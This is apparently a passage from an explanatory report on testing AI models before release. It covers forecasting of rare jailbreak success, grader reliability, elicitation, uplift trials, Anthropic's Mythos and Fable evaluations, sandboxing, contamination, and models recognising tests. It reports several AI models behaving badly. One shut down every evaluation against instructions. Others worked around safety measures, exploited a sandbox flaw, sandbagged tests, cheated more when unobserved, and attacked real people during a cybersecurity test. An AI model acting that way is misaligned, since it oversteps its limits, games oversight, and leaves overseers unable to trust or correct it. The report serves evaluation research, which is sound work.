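For example, suppose the prompt at the edge of the riskiest 1% succeeds one time in a million (10⁻⁶), and the prompt at the edge of the riskiest 0.1% succeeds one time in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). A tenfold increase in prompts has reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would each reduce it by another third, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 100,000 prompts should therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, although none in the sample came close to that. The same curve gives the chance that at least one prompt succeeds, which can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to succeed.

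Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts for each, made forecasts from small samples and checked them against much larger ones. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in which they forecast the worst prompt's risk, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method underestimated the risk, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on all the prompts in the sample. Some errors were large, and the average miss was equivalent to a factor of about 50.

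Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could phrase the same instructions in many ways. The forecasts are also sensitive to chance, because each depends on only ten prompts.

The assumption most likely to fail is that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in the test. Attackers learn which wordings work and change their prompts, and Jones and colleagues did not test the method under such a shift. Their largest simulated release had 500,000 prompts, while popular models receive billions a day.

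*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses less computation to estimate the probability of rare harmful answers by steering a model towards such answers and then correcting for the steering. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) uses Jones and colleagues' method and trains agents so that their rare failures are easier to forecast.

### When the scorer is wrong

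These calculations assume that the answers were scored correctly. More questions reduce the effect of luck, but they do not remove a grader's consistent mistakes. If a grader misses half of all failures, a clean record over 10,000 trials is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.06% instead of 0.03%. If the grader also flags 1% of harmless conversations, it will raise about 100 false alarms in 10,000, which could far outnumber the real failures. People would have to check the flagged conversations before estimating the failure rate.

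Testers often check a grader by measuring how often it agrees with another. Simple agreement can mislead when one answer is very common. Two graders who each mark 95% of answers "safe" at random, without reading them, will agree about 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

A measure of agreement corrected for chance is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) examined 55 papers on evaluating agents and found that 26 reported no such measure. Caban chose the papers to illustrate different problems, so the share may not hold for the whole field.

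AI models now grade many tests because human graders are slow and expensive. Caban cites a study by Gurram in which two people agreed at a kappa of 0.835, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini, a small AI model, reached 0.567, a panel of three AI models reached 0.432, and automatic text matching reached 0.049. Newer models may do better, but the panel scored lower than the single small model, so adding graders does not guarantee better grading.

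The difficulty of the judgement matters too. Caban and three AI models agreed well on which statistic a paper reported, but much less on whether that statistic was the right one. The AI models also had to quote their evidence, and 8–10% of the quotations did not appear in the papers.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends checking AI graders against human judgements on a representative sample. It also suggests prediction-powered inference, in which an AI grader scores every answer and people score a small random sample. The tester uses the sample to estimate the grader's average error and correct the overall score. A small random sample may contain no rare failures, so the tester also needs to check known failures to learn how many the grader misses.

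Errors build up when a grader scores a long agent task step by step. Suppose a run passes only if the grader approves all 50 steps, and the grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps. If these mistakes are independent, a flawless run has about a 36% chance of passing (0.98⁵⁰).

Caban applies similar multiplication to the stages of an evaluation: generating tasks, simulating users and judging results. If these stages keep 70%, 80% and 75% of the valid signal, 42% remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic. The figure is only a rough warning because the calculation assumes independent errors and multiplies three different kinds of measurement.

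Testers can avoid the build-up across steps by scoring only the final result, but they may then miss a forbidden action along the way. The check can also be badly designed. In one set of airline-booking tasks that Caban cites, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the time.

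## What developers test before release

Developers can use statistical methods to decide how many trials to run, but not which harms to look for or which tasks to use. They choose the harms and tasks before testing begins, and those choices limit what the results can show.

### From a possible harm to a test

Other industries manage risk in a fixed order, which Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, apply to AI: plan, identify the risks, analyse them, judge whether they are acceptable, and reduce them. For an AI model, the testing comes down to six steps:

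1. List the ways harm could occur, including who might cause it and what they would need from the model.
2. Choose tests that stand for those harms, since nobody can safely test the harm itself.
3. Set thresholds before seeing any scores. A threshold is a result that would call for stronger safeguards or a delay.
4. Elicit the model's best performance by giving it the prompts, tools and time it needs.
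5. Score the results and compare them with the thresholds.
6. Test again if the model, its safeguards or its tools change.

Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons illustrate the first three steps. They describe two scenarios. In CB-1, a model significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon. In CB-2, a model replaces the experts whose scarcity makes it hard for even a well-funded team to develop a new type of weapon. Anthropic picks tasks that people in these scenarios would have to complete, and for each task it sets a score above which it considers the model's ability notable.

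Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. Tests based on an incomplete list will miss the misuses that are not on it.

A test can also be a poor stand-in for the harm it is meant to measure. One of Anthropic's tests checks whether a model can design DNA fragments that get past screening by companies that make DNA to order. The automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that would not, so Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

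Thresholds constrain a developer only if it abides by them. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run online influence campaigns, and the model scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier for manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy for current models and the people being influenced were simulated. Both objections are reasonable, but Anthropic could have known before running the test that the people were simulated.

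Changing the test can affect scores as much as changing the model. Anthropic updated the software for a set of virology questions and re-scored two older models. Under the old software, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56. Under the new software, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59.

### What each type of test can support

| Type of test | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it can support |
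|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | Hard tasks that stand for steps towards a harm, given to a model without safeguards | The share of tasks completed, or how far the model got | The model can do this or, after strong elicitation, probably cannot |
| Strength of safeguards | Forbidden requests and attempts to get round the filters, given to the system as customers receive it | The share blocked, the effort needed to get through, and the harmless requests blocked by mistake | The safeguards hold against attackers with this much skill and time |
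| Behavioural tendencies | Situations in which the model could lie, break a rule or assist with misuse | How often it does so | The model rarely does this in situations like these |
| Reliability in intended uses | Realistic work with results that someone can check | Accuracy, consistency and the rate of invented facts | The system does this work to this standard |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists who are free to try whatever they think might work | Examples of failures, and the experts' ratings | This failure exists (but not that no others do) |

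A developer often needs two of these tests to support one claim. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, which Anthropic describes as its strongest yet at cyberattacks. To make Fable 5.1 safe for the public, Anthropic added a filter that monitors the model's internal activity and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A second AI model then helps decide whether to block the conversation. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests. Anthropic therefore reports no cyberattack scores for Fable 5.1, and the claim that it adds no danger depends on how well the filters resist attack. Anthropic's evidence suggests that defeating them is extremely difficult but not impossible.

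A model's tendencies depend on the system around it. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did better when given the safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website. A customer who builds a product on the model without those instructions cannot assume the better result. Some models also recognise when they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity connected this recognition to the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts.

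A single score can hide a change that matters to users. Without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. A student revising for a quiz might prefer the newer model, but a pharmacist checking a dose might prefer the older one because it gave fewer wrong answers.

### Elicitation

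If a model completes a dangerous task, it can do the task. If it fails, the tester has learned only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that much time. A test score is therefore a lower limit on what the model can do, and elicitation is the work of bringing that limit closer to the truth. Testers have several ways to do this:

- They can remove refusals. A model that declines to answer a question about a virus may know the answer, so developers test a "helpful-only" version that they have trained to comply.
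- They can improve the instructions. In a test of exploiting software flaws, Anthropic ran one set of trials in which the model made a single attempt and another in which an automatic message told it to keep trying whenever it gave up early.
- They can add tools, such as web search, a code editor or specialist software.
- They can allow more computation. In a biology test, Anthropic raised the time limit from two hours to 24 and gave the model eight scored reports from earlier attempts by another model. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure.
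- They can train the model further on examples of the task.

A model that fails a task once may also succeed if it is given more attempts, and one success is enough for a criminal who can tell a good answer from a bad one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that succeeds 5% of the time will probably fail a single trial, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50.

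A developer's team may have a few weeks to test a model before release, and outside testers often have less. After release, thousands of people may spend months looking for better prompts and tools. The research groups METR and Epoch AI had so little time to test Claude Mythos Preview that *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card, treats their results as a lower bound. If a developer releases a model as harmless because it failed a task with one simple prompt, a skilled user may soon get it to do that task.

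Tests of helpful-only versions, which are trained not to refuse, can underestimate what the underlying model can do. Anthropic found that the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused dangerous biology tasks or did them badly. The training that removes refusals may also make a model worse at the tasks being tested.

Testing cannot prove that a model is unable to do something, but the evidence is stronger if the tester keeps adding prompts, tools and computation until the score stops rising. Reading the failed attempts also helps, because a model that stopped when a program crashed might succeed on another try, while one that misunderstood the chemistry every time probably would not. Developers can also set the threshold below the level of capability they fear, to leave room for improvements that users discover later. To test what customers can depend on, the tester should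 instead use ordinary prompts and settings, because most customers will.

### Controlled trials of AI assistance

A model that scores well on a virology exam may make little difference to someone trying to grow a virus. To measure that difference, researchers give some people the model, withhold it from others and compare the results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) contains 33 guidelines for such trials, drawn from medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. Many people call these trials "uplift" studies, but organisations use the word differently. The UK's AI institute uses it for the help a model gives to people who intend harm. OpenAI has used it for improvements from one version of a model to the next, which can be measured without human participants.

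Suppose person i would score Yᵢ(1) with the model and Yᵢ(0) without it. The model's effect on that person is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), but nobody can observe both scores, because the same person cannot do the task for the first time twice. Researchers therefore randomly assign people to work with or without the model. On average, the two groups then have the same skill and motivation, so the difference between their average scores estimates the average effect. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might choose the model, and researchers would mistake the effect of their motivation for an effect of the model.

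Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one such trial, which tested how much Claude helps people plan to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

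With groups that small, only a large effect is detectable. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of s, and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference is s√(2/n). With nine people in each group and a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 9.4 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 20 points either way. Under the guidelines, a new effect should meet a stricter significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before anyone announces it, so the difference would have to exceed about 31 points.

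Some members of the comparison group may also use an AI system on their phones, and some members of the assisted group may ignore the one they were given. Suppose the model raises the score of anyone who uses it by E points. If a share a of the assisted group uses it, and a share b of the comparison group uses something equally good, the expected difference between the groups is (a − b)E. With a true benefit of 20 points, 90% use in the assisted group and 20% in the comparison group, the expected difference is 14 points. In a safety test this error is dangerous because it makes the model look less helpful to an attacker than it is. The guidelines therefore recommend monitoring what participants use. Where colleagues or classmates might share answers, researchers should assign whole teams or classes to one condition. They should also keep the model version fixed, since an update halfway through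 would mean that participants had used two different products.

What a trial measures depends on its comparison group. Comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet measures the model's total contribution. If the comparison group has last year's model, the trial measures only what the new one adds, and a series of small gains can add up to a large one without any single comparison looking alarming. But if anyone can already download a similar model, an internet-only comparison exaggerates the effect of releasing another. Many developers' thresholds refer to increases in what people can do without stating whether those people already use AI.

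Even a well-run trial estimates only the average effect for one group of people, on one task, with one version of one model. A few skilled participants may gain far more than the average. A better written plan does not show that its author could carry it out in a laboratory, where practical skill matters and experiments go wrong. AI can also raise scores by making weak work read fluently, so graders need criteria that fluent writing alone cannot satisfy. Results from graduates recruited in one country may not apply to people with different training, or to the same people a year later, when they have learned to use the tools.

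### The tests behind Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. It ran most of the tests itself, generally using Mythos 5.1 to measure what the underlying model can do and Fable 5.1 to measure what the public would encounter. These are some of the results for dangerous capabilities:

| Test | Version tested | Level set in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
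| Two long virology tasks | Partly an earlier helpful-only version | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Partly an earlier helpful-only version | Experts' average, 0.221 | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | Partly an earlier helpful-only version | All 10 pathogens | 1 of 10 |
| Analysing and designing RNA sequences | Final version | Better than 75% of 57 human participants | Exceeded |
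| Finding the causes of real engineering faults at Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | At least 85% for a model that could replace research staff | Below 85% |
| Exploiting 41 flaws in a web browser's code | Mythos 5.1, safeguards off | None given | 11.8 of 16 steps on average |

The version column needs careful reading because Anthropic's summary and detailed account differ. In the summary, Anthropic attributes all the catastrophic-risk results to the final version, but in the detailed account it explains that several biology scores came from the earlier helpful-only version, because refusals would otherwise have lowered them.

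Based on these results, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-1, the threshold for helping people with basic training, and applied the matching safeguards. The model also passed the levels set for the CB-2 tests, but Anthropic regards passing them as necessary but not sufficient for crossing CB-2. It decided that the model had not crossed CB-2, mainly because experts who worked with the model found that it rarely produced new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans, sometimes misreported the conclusions of published research and missed how errors build up over a long project.

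That decision depends on very few people. Experts rated the model's help from 0 (nothing beyond a simple web search) to 4 (insights that only a world-leading expert could offer). The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. Three ratings are too few to tell whether the third chemist used the model badly or the other two were easily impressed. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts and criticises Anthropic for not asking an outside group to check the claim about CB-2.

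The conclusion is also weaker because the experts generally worked with the helpful-only version, which Anthropic suspects has the disqualifying weaknesses to a greater degree than the final model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, so it kept its conclusion, though with modestly less confidence.

Another exercise tested whether AI lets non-specialist biologists match specialists. Five biologists, each working with someone skilled in using AI models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the five teams included specialists in plant disease. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best non-specialist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. However, every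 team had the model, so there was no control group for measuring its effect, and those seven participants had not tried the task without it.

Either of two conditions would cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, for which Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of pace due to AI. Its main evidence that Mythos 5.1 did not meet the first condition was the experience of its own staff, who had used the model for their daily work and did not think it was close. Anthropic no longer runs many of its older automated tests of research skill because recent models have exceeded the best human scores on them. METR had access to the model for ten working days and also relied on an interview and on 212 benchmark scores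 that Anthropic supplied. It concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it had not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next pair on 9 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the biology results from the new system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. No report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The teams lost time to problems with the software around the model, so a team with better tools might do better than the exercise suggests. Mowshowitz agrees that the model does not cross CB-2 but asks what number would have shown that it did. If nobody has named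 that number and each model is only slightly better than the last, Anthropic may not notice when a model crosses CB-2.

He disagrees with Anthropic's decision that the model does not cross the threshold for automated research. Days before the release, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, which is close to or beyond the doubling Anthropic looks for.

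### What the European Code of Practice requires

Developers who sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice commit to much the same sequence. They must assess four risks in every model the chapter covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They write scenarios for each risk, define in advance the levels of risk they will accept, and test the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The Code lists question sets, practical tasks, red-teaming and controlled trials with people as examples of such methods. Signatories also commit to open-ended testing, which can reveal dangers that no scenario anticipated.

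The Code asks signatories to put as much effort into eliciting a model's abilities as a realistic attacker could, and to reduce the chance that the model hides them. Trying one prompt would not meet this standard. The Code also asks for evidence that the tests are valid and reproducible by others, and for separate tests of whether the safeguards work.

Anthropic lists the Code among the rules its compliance framework addresses, and its tests of Mythos 5.1 follow this outline closely. The greatest doubt is about the use of independent external evaluators, which the Code requires except in some cases, such as when a model is as safe as one already assessed or when the developer cannot find anyone qualified. METR examined the model's research abilities, and outside experts took part in the biology exercises, but according to the LessWrong reviewers, no third party assessed the conclusion about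 chemical and biological weapons. Whether this satisfies the Code depends partly on a fuller report, which signatories send to the European Commission's AI Office and need not publish.

The Code requires the full assessment before a model goes on the European market. During development, it calls for lighter tests at points the developer chooses, such as when the model reaches a certain size or when more people gain access to it.

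### Testing before staff use the model

Staff use a new model on the company's own systems before release, so a model that ignores instructions could damage research or expose secrets there. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki summary of that model's system card, describes a case in which the model was supposed to end one evaluation but instead shut down every evaluation running on the system, despite explicit warnings to be careful.

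Developers also rely on internal use as evidence. Staff experience was Anthropic's main reason for concluding that Mythos 5.1 could not replace its researchers, and only internal monitoring showed how the model behaved in real work. In fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, or fewer than 100 per million, the model worked around safety measures or started other AI agents with permission checks turned off. Collecting this evidence exposes the developer's own systems to the model, so the developer needs some assurance of the model's safety first.

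Anthropic tried to get that assurance by reviewing Mythos Preview for 24 hours. Specialists tried to get the model to copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) out of the company, and checked whether it was deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities. They also gave it a week's worth of real requests that staff had made to earlier coding agents and examined what it did. A day is enough to find common problems, but not ones that appear once in many thousands of tasks.

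### Containing the tests

Testing a model can cause damage. To find out whether a model can break into computers, for example, a tester removes its safeguards, gives it hacking tools and prompts it to keep trying. Testers therefore run the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should stop its actions from affecting anything outside.

Sandboxes sometimes fail to contain the models inside them. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that models under test had affected outside systems. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. It still thought its arguments probably supported a rating of "very low", but it was less certain of them. Soon afterwards, an outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox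 to read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

One precaution is to cut the sandbox off from the internet, as Anthropic did in one of its biology tests. This protects outsiders but makes some tests less realistic. A model working with copies of websites may perform worse than it would on the real ones, and it may more easily tell that it is being tested. Testers can reduce this loss of realism by building better copies, using fake accounts and passwords that give no access to real systems, and having a person approve any action that would leave the sandbox.

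## When a model recognises the test or has seen the answers

A tester can use enough questions, an accurate grader and a secure sandbox, and still get a misleading score. The model may have seen the answers during training. The developer may have adjusted the model until it did well on that test. Or the model may recognise the test and behave differently than it would with customers.

### Answers in the training data

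Developers train models on text from the internet, which includes many benchmarks and their answers. Researchers call it contamination when a benchmark's questions end up in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain type of problem, and a fifth of a benchmark's questions were in its training data. If it has memorised all of those answers, it scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%. That score is correct for this benchmark, but it overstates by 8 points how well the model would do on new problems of the same type.

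The clearest sign that a model has already seen a benchmark's questions is a lower score on new questions of the same kind. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote new school mathematics problems to match GSM8K in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models' scores barely dropped. A drop can also mean that the new questions are harder, so it helps to check whether scores also drop for models that never saw the old ones. Another sign is that a model can continue a benchmark question word for word from its opening. A model that can't do this may still have learned from a translation or a paraphrase.

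### Tuning to the test

A developer can inflate a score without training on the answers, by testing many versions and reporting the best result. Suppose 27 versions each have a true accuracy of 80%, and each takes a test of 500 questions. The standard error of each score is 1.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest score will on average be about 3.6 points above the true accuracy. The gain is smaller if all the versions answer the same questions, because their errors are then correlated.

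Developers can also train a model towards whatever a test rewards. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Meta had entered an experimental version optimised for conversation. The version it released to the public later ranked 32nd. The second-place ranking was accurate for the experimental version, but it did not support a claim about the public one.

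Practice on similar tasks is not a problem if it improves the underlying ability. A model is more likely to have been tuned to a particular test if its score on that test rises much more than its scores on other tests of the same ability, or falls when the tester changes the format.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Until 2015, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. American laboratories test cars on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds. The software monitored signs such as the steering wheel's position, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. When these matched a test, the software ran the emissions controls fully. On the road it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

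The laboratories measured the emissions accurately, and repeating their tests would have given the same result. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with portable equipment on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit.

An AI model can learn during training to recognise tests without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests. A model may also notice a test without behaving any differently.

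### Why noticing a test matters

Suppose a model believes it is in a test in a share q of test runs, and wrongly believes this in a share r of real conversations. Its failure rate is a when it believes it is in a test and b when it does not. The failure rate is then qa + (1 − q)b in the test and ra + (1 − r)b in real use. Subtracting the first from the second gives:

hidden failure rate = (q − r)(b − a)

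If a model fails equally often whether or not it suspects a test, the test result is unbiased, however often it suspects one. But suppose the model suspects a test 99% of the time during testing and 5% of the time in real use, and fails 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time otherwise. The test will show a failure rate of about 0.12%, while the rate in real use is about 1.9%.

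Noticing also makes b harder to estimate. If the model notices 99% of tests, only 10 of 1,000 runs show how it behaves when it doesn't notice. Ten runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. The tester also may not know which ten runs they are. The formula does not include whether the model mentions the test in its written reasoning. Such remarks are evidence of noticing, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

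### How often models notice

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they chose up to five questions that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. They calculated the chance that the model would rate a random test transcript as more like a test than a random real one. This measure, AUROC, is 0.5 for guesswork and 1 for perfect discrimination. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several releases old.

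OpenAI found a sharper contrast with its own data. In Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from six groups of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions, made most tests recognisable.

Asking a model directly whether it is being tested may itself make it suspicious, and the model could hide what it knows. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has checked.

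Testers can instead read the model's written reasoning. In 96% of runs of one test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It does not show how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or how often it changed its behaviour.

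A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning. According to the news site Forkast, the research group Apollo Research found explicit remarks about alignment tests in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may recognise tests less often, or it may only mention them less often.

Researchers can also look for test awareness in a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from real ones. Anthropic has an investigator examine internal activity during its audits, and an AI judge scores the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the activity connects awareness of a test to a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared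 with 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. As cheema points out, Anthropic does not report whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as "significant, and not always verbalized". Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument the possibility that such awareness is more common than the company believes.

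### Whether models act on it

An experimenter can tell a model that it is in a test and see what changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempts models to cheat. Adding a line describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

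Hsu and Arnesen's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing what the test measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the description was correct. This may explain the apparent conflict with the Fable 5.2 result, because peralice's line hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence.

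Recognising a test may make a model behave better, because it expects a grade, or worse, because it thinks that nothing in a simulation matters. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

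Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

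### Deliberate underperformance

A model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities to avoid restrictions. Researchers call deliberate underperformance sandbagging. It undermines claims that a model cannot do something, because the model may have failed on purpose.

AISI reported in December 2025 that some models could strategically underperform when asked to, but that it had no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

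*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, describes a test that gave OpenAI's o3 model a reason to underperform but no instruction to do so. The model learned that a high score on a set of questions would block its release. An early version underperformed in 1.7% of samples and the released version in 10.8%. Reasoning about the evaluation increased during training when a high score would block release but not when a low score would. This shows that a model can underperform without anyone asking it to, but the scenario was artificial and gave o3 an obvious reason.

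AISI ran an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform, and another tried ten methods of identifying them but could not do so reliably. Testers can also train a suspect model on correct examples of the task to draw out any ability it is hiding. An improvement does not prove that the model was sandbagging, because it may have learned the task from the examples.

### Private and fresh questions

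Keeping test questions private prevents a model from learning them from the internet and prevents its developer from tuning the model to them. This protection weakens with use. If a tester sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to keep a copy. Repeated use of the same private set also lets the developer select the model version that scores best on it. Replacing the questions solves both problems but makes scores from different years harder to compare.

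New questions do little to stop a model from noticing a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists memory of well-known benchmarks as one way models recognise tests. Keeping the questions secret removes that clue but leaves the others. GPT-5.2 identified as tests 98.9% of transcripts from one of OpenAI's private question sets and 99.5% from a private programming test.

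### Tests built from real usage

A test made from real conversations contains fewer clues. OpenAI published an early version of this method, which it called production evaluations, in December 2025. Williams and colleagues developed it into a forecast of what will happen after release:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model and remove identifying details.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply.
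3. Use AI graders to count known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and search for new kinds.
4. Treat the rate of each kind as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations and compare the results.

GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% for real ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of a kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

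For GPT-5.4, the forecasts of exact rates were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

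Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and websites that change, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI had another AI model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original files and records of earlier responses, an AI judge mistook the simulation for the real run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

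Developers also cannot learn from old conversations how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. A random sample may contain none of the rare attacks that cause the worst failures, so developers still need tests that look for those failures directly. Outsiders without OpenAI's data can make forecasts from public conversations, though less accurately. Forecasts from one public collection were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data.

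### Changing what happens inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internals can suppress the activity associated with recognising a test and run the test again. This gives them an estimate of b, the failure rate when the model does not recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests. Adjusting its internal activity made it behave in a test as it did with real users.

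*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Apollo Research head Hobbhahn, describes how suppressing features related to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model remark on tests less and misbehave more. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, reports that suppression made that model more willing to assist with misuse but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it.

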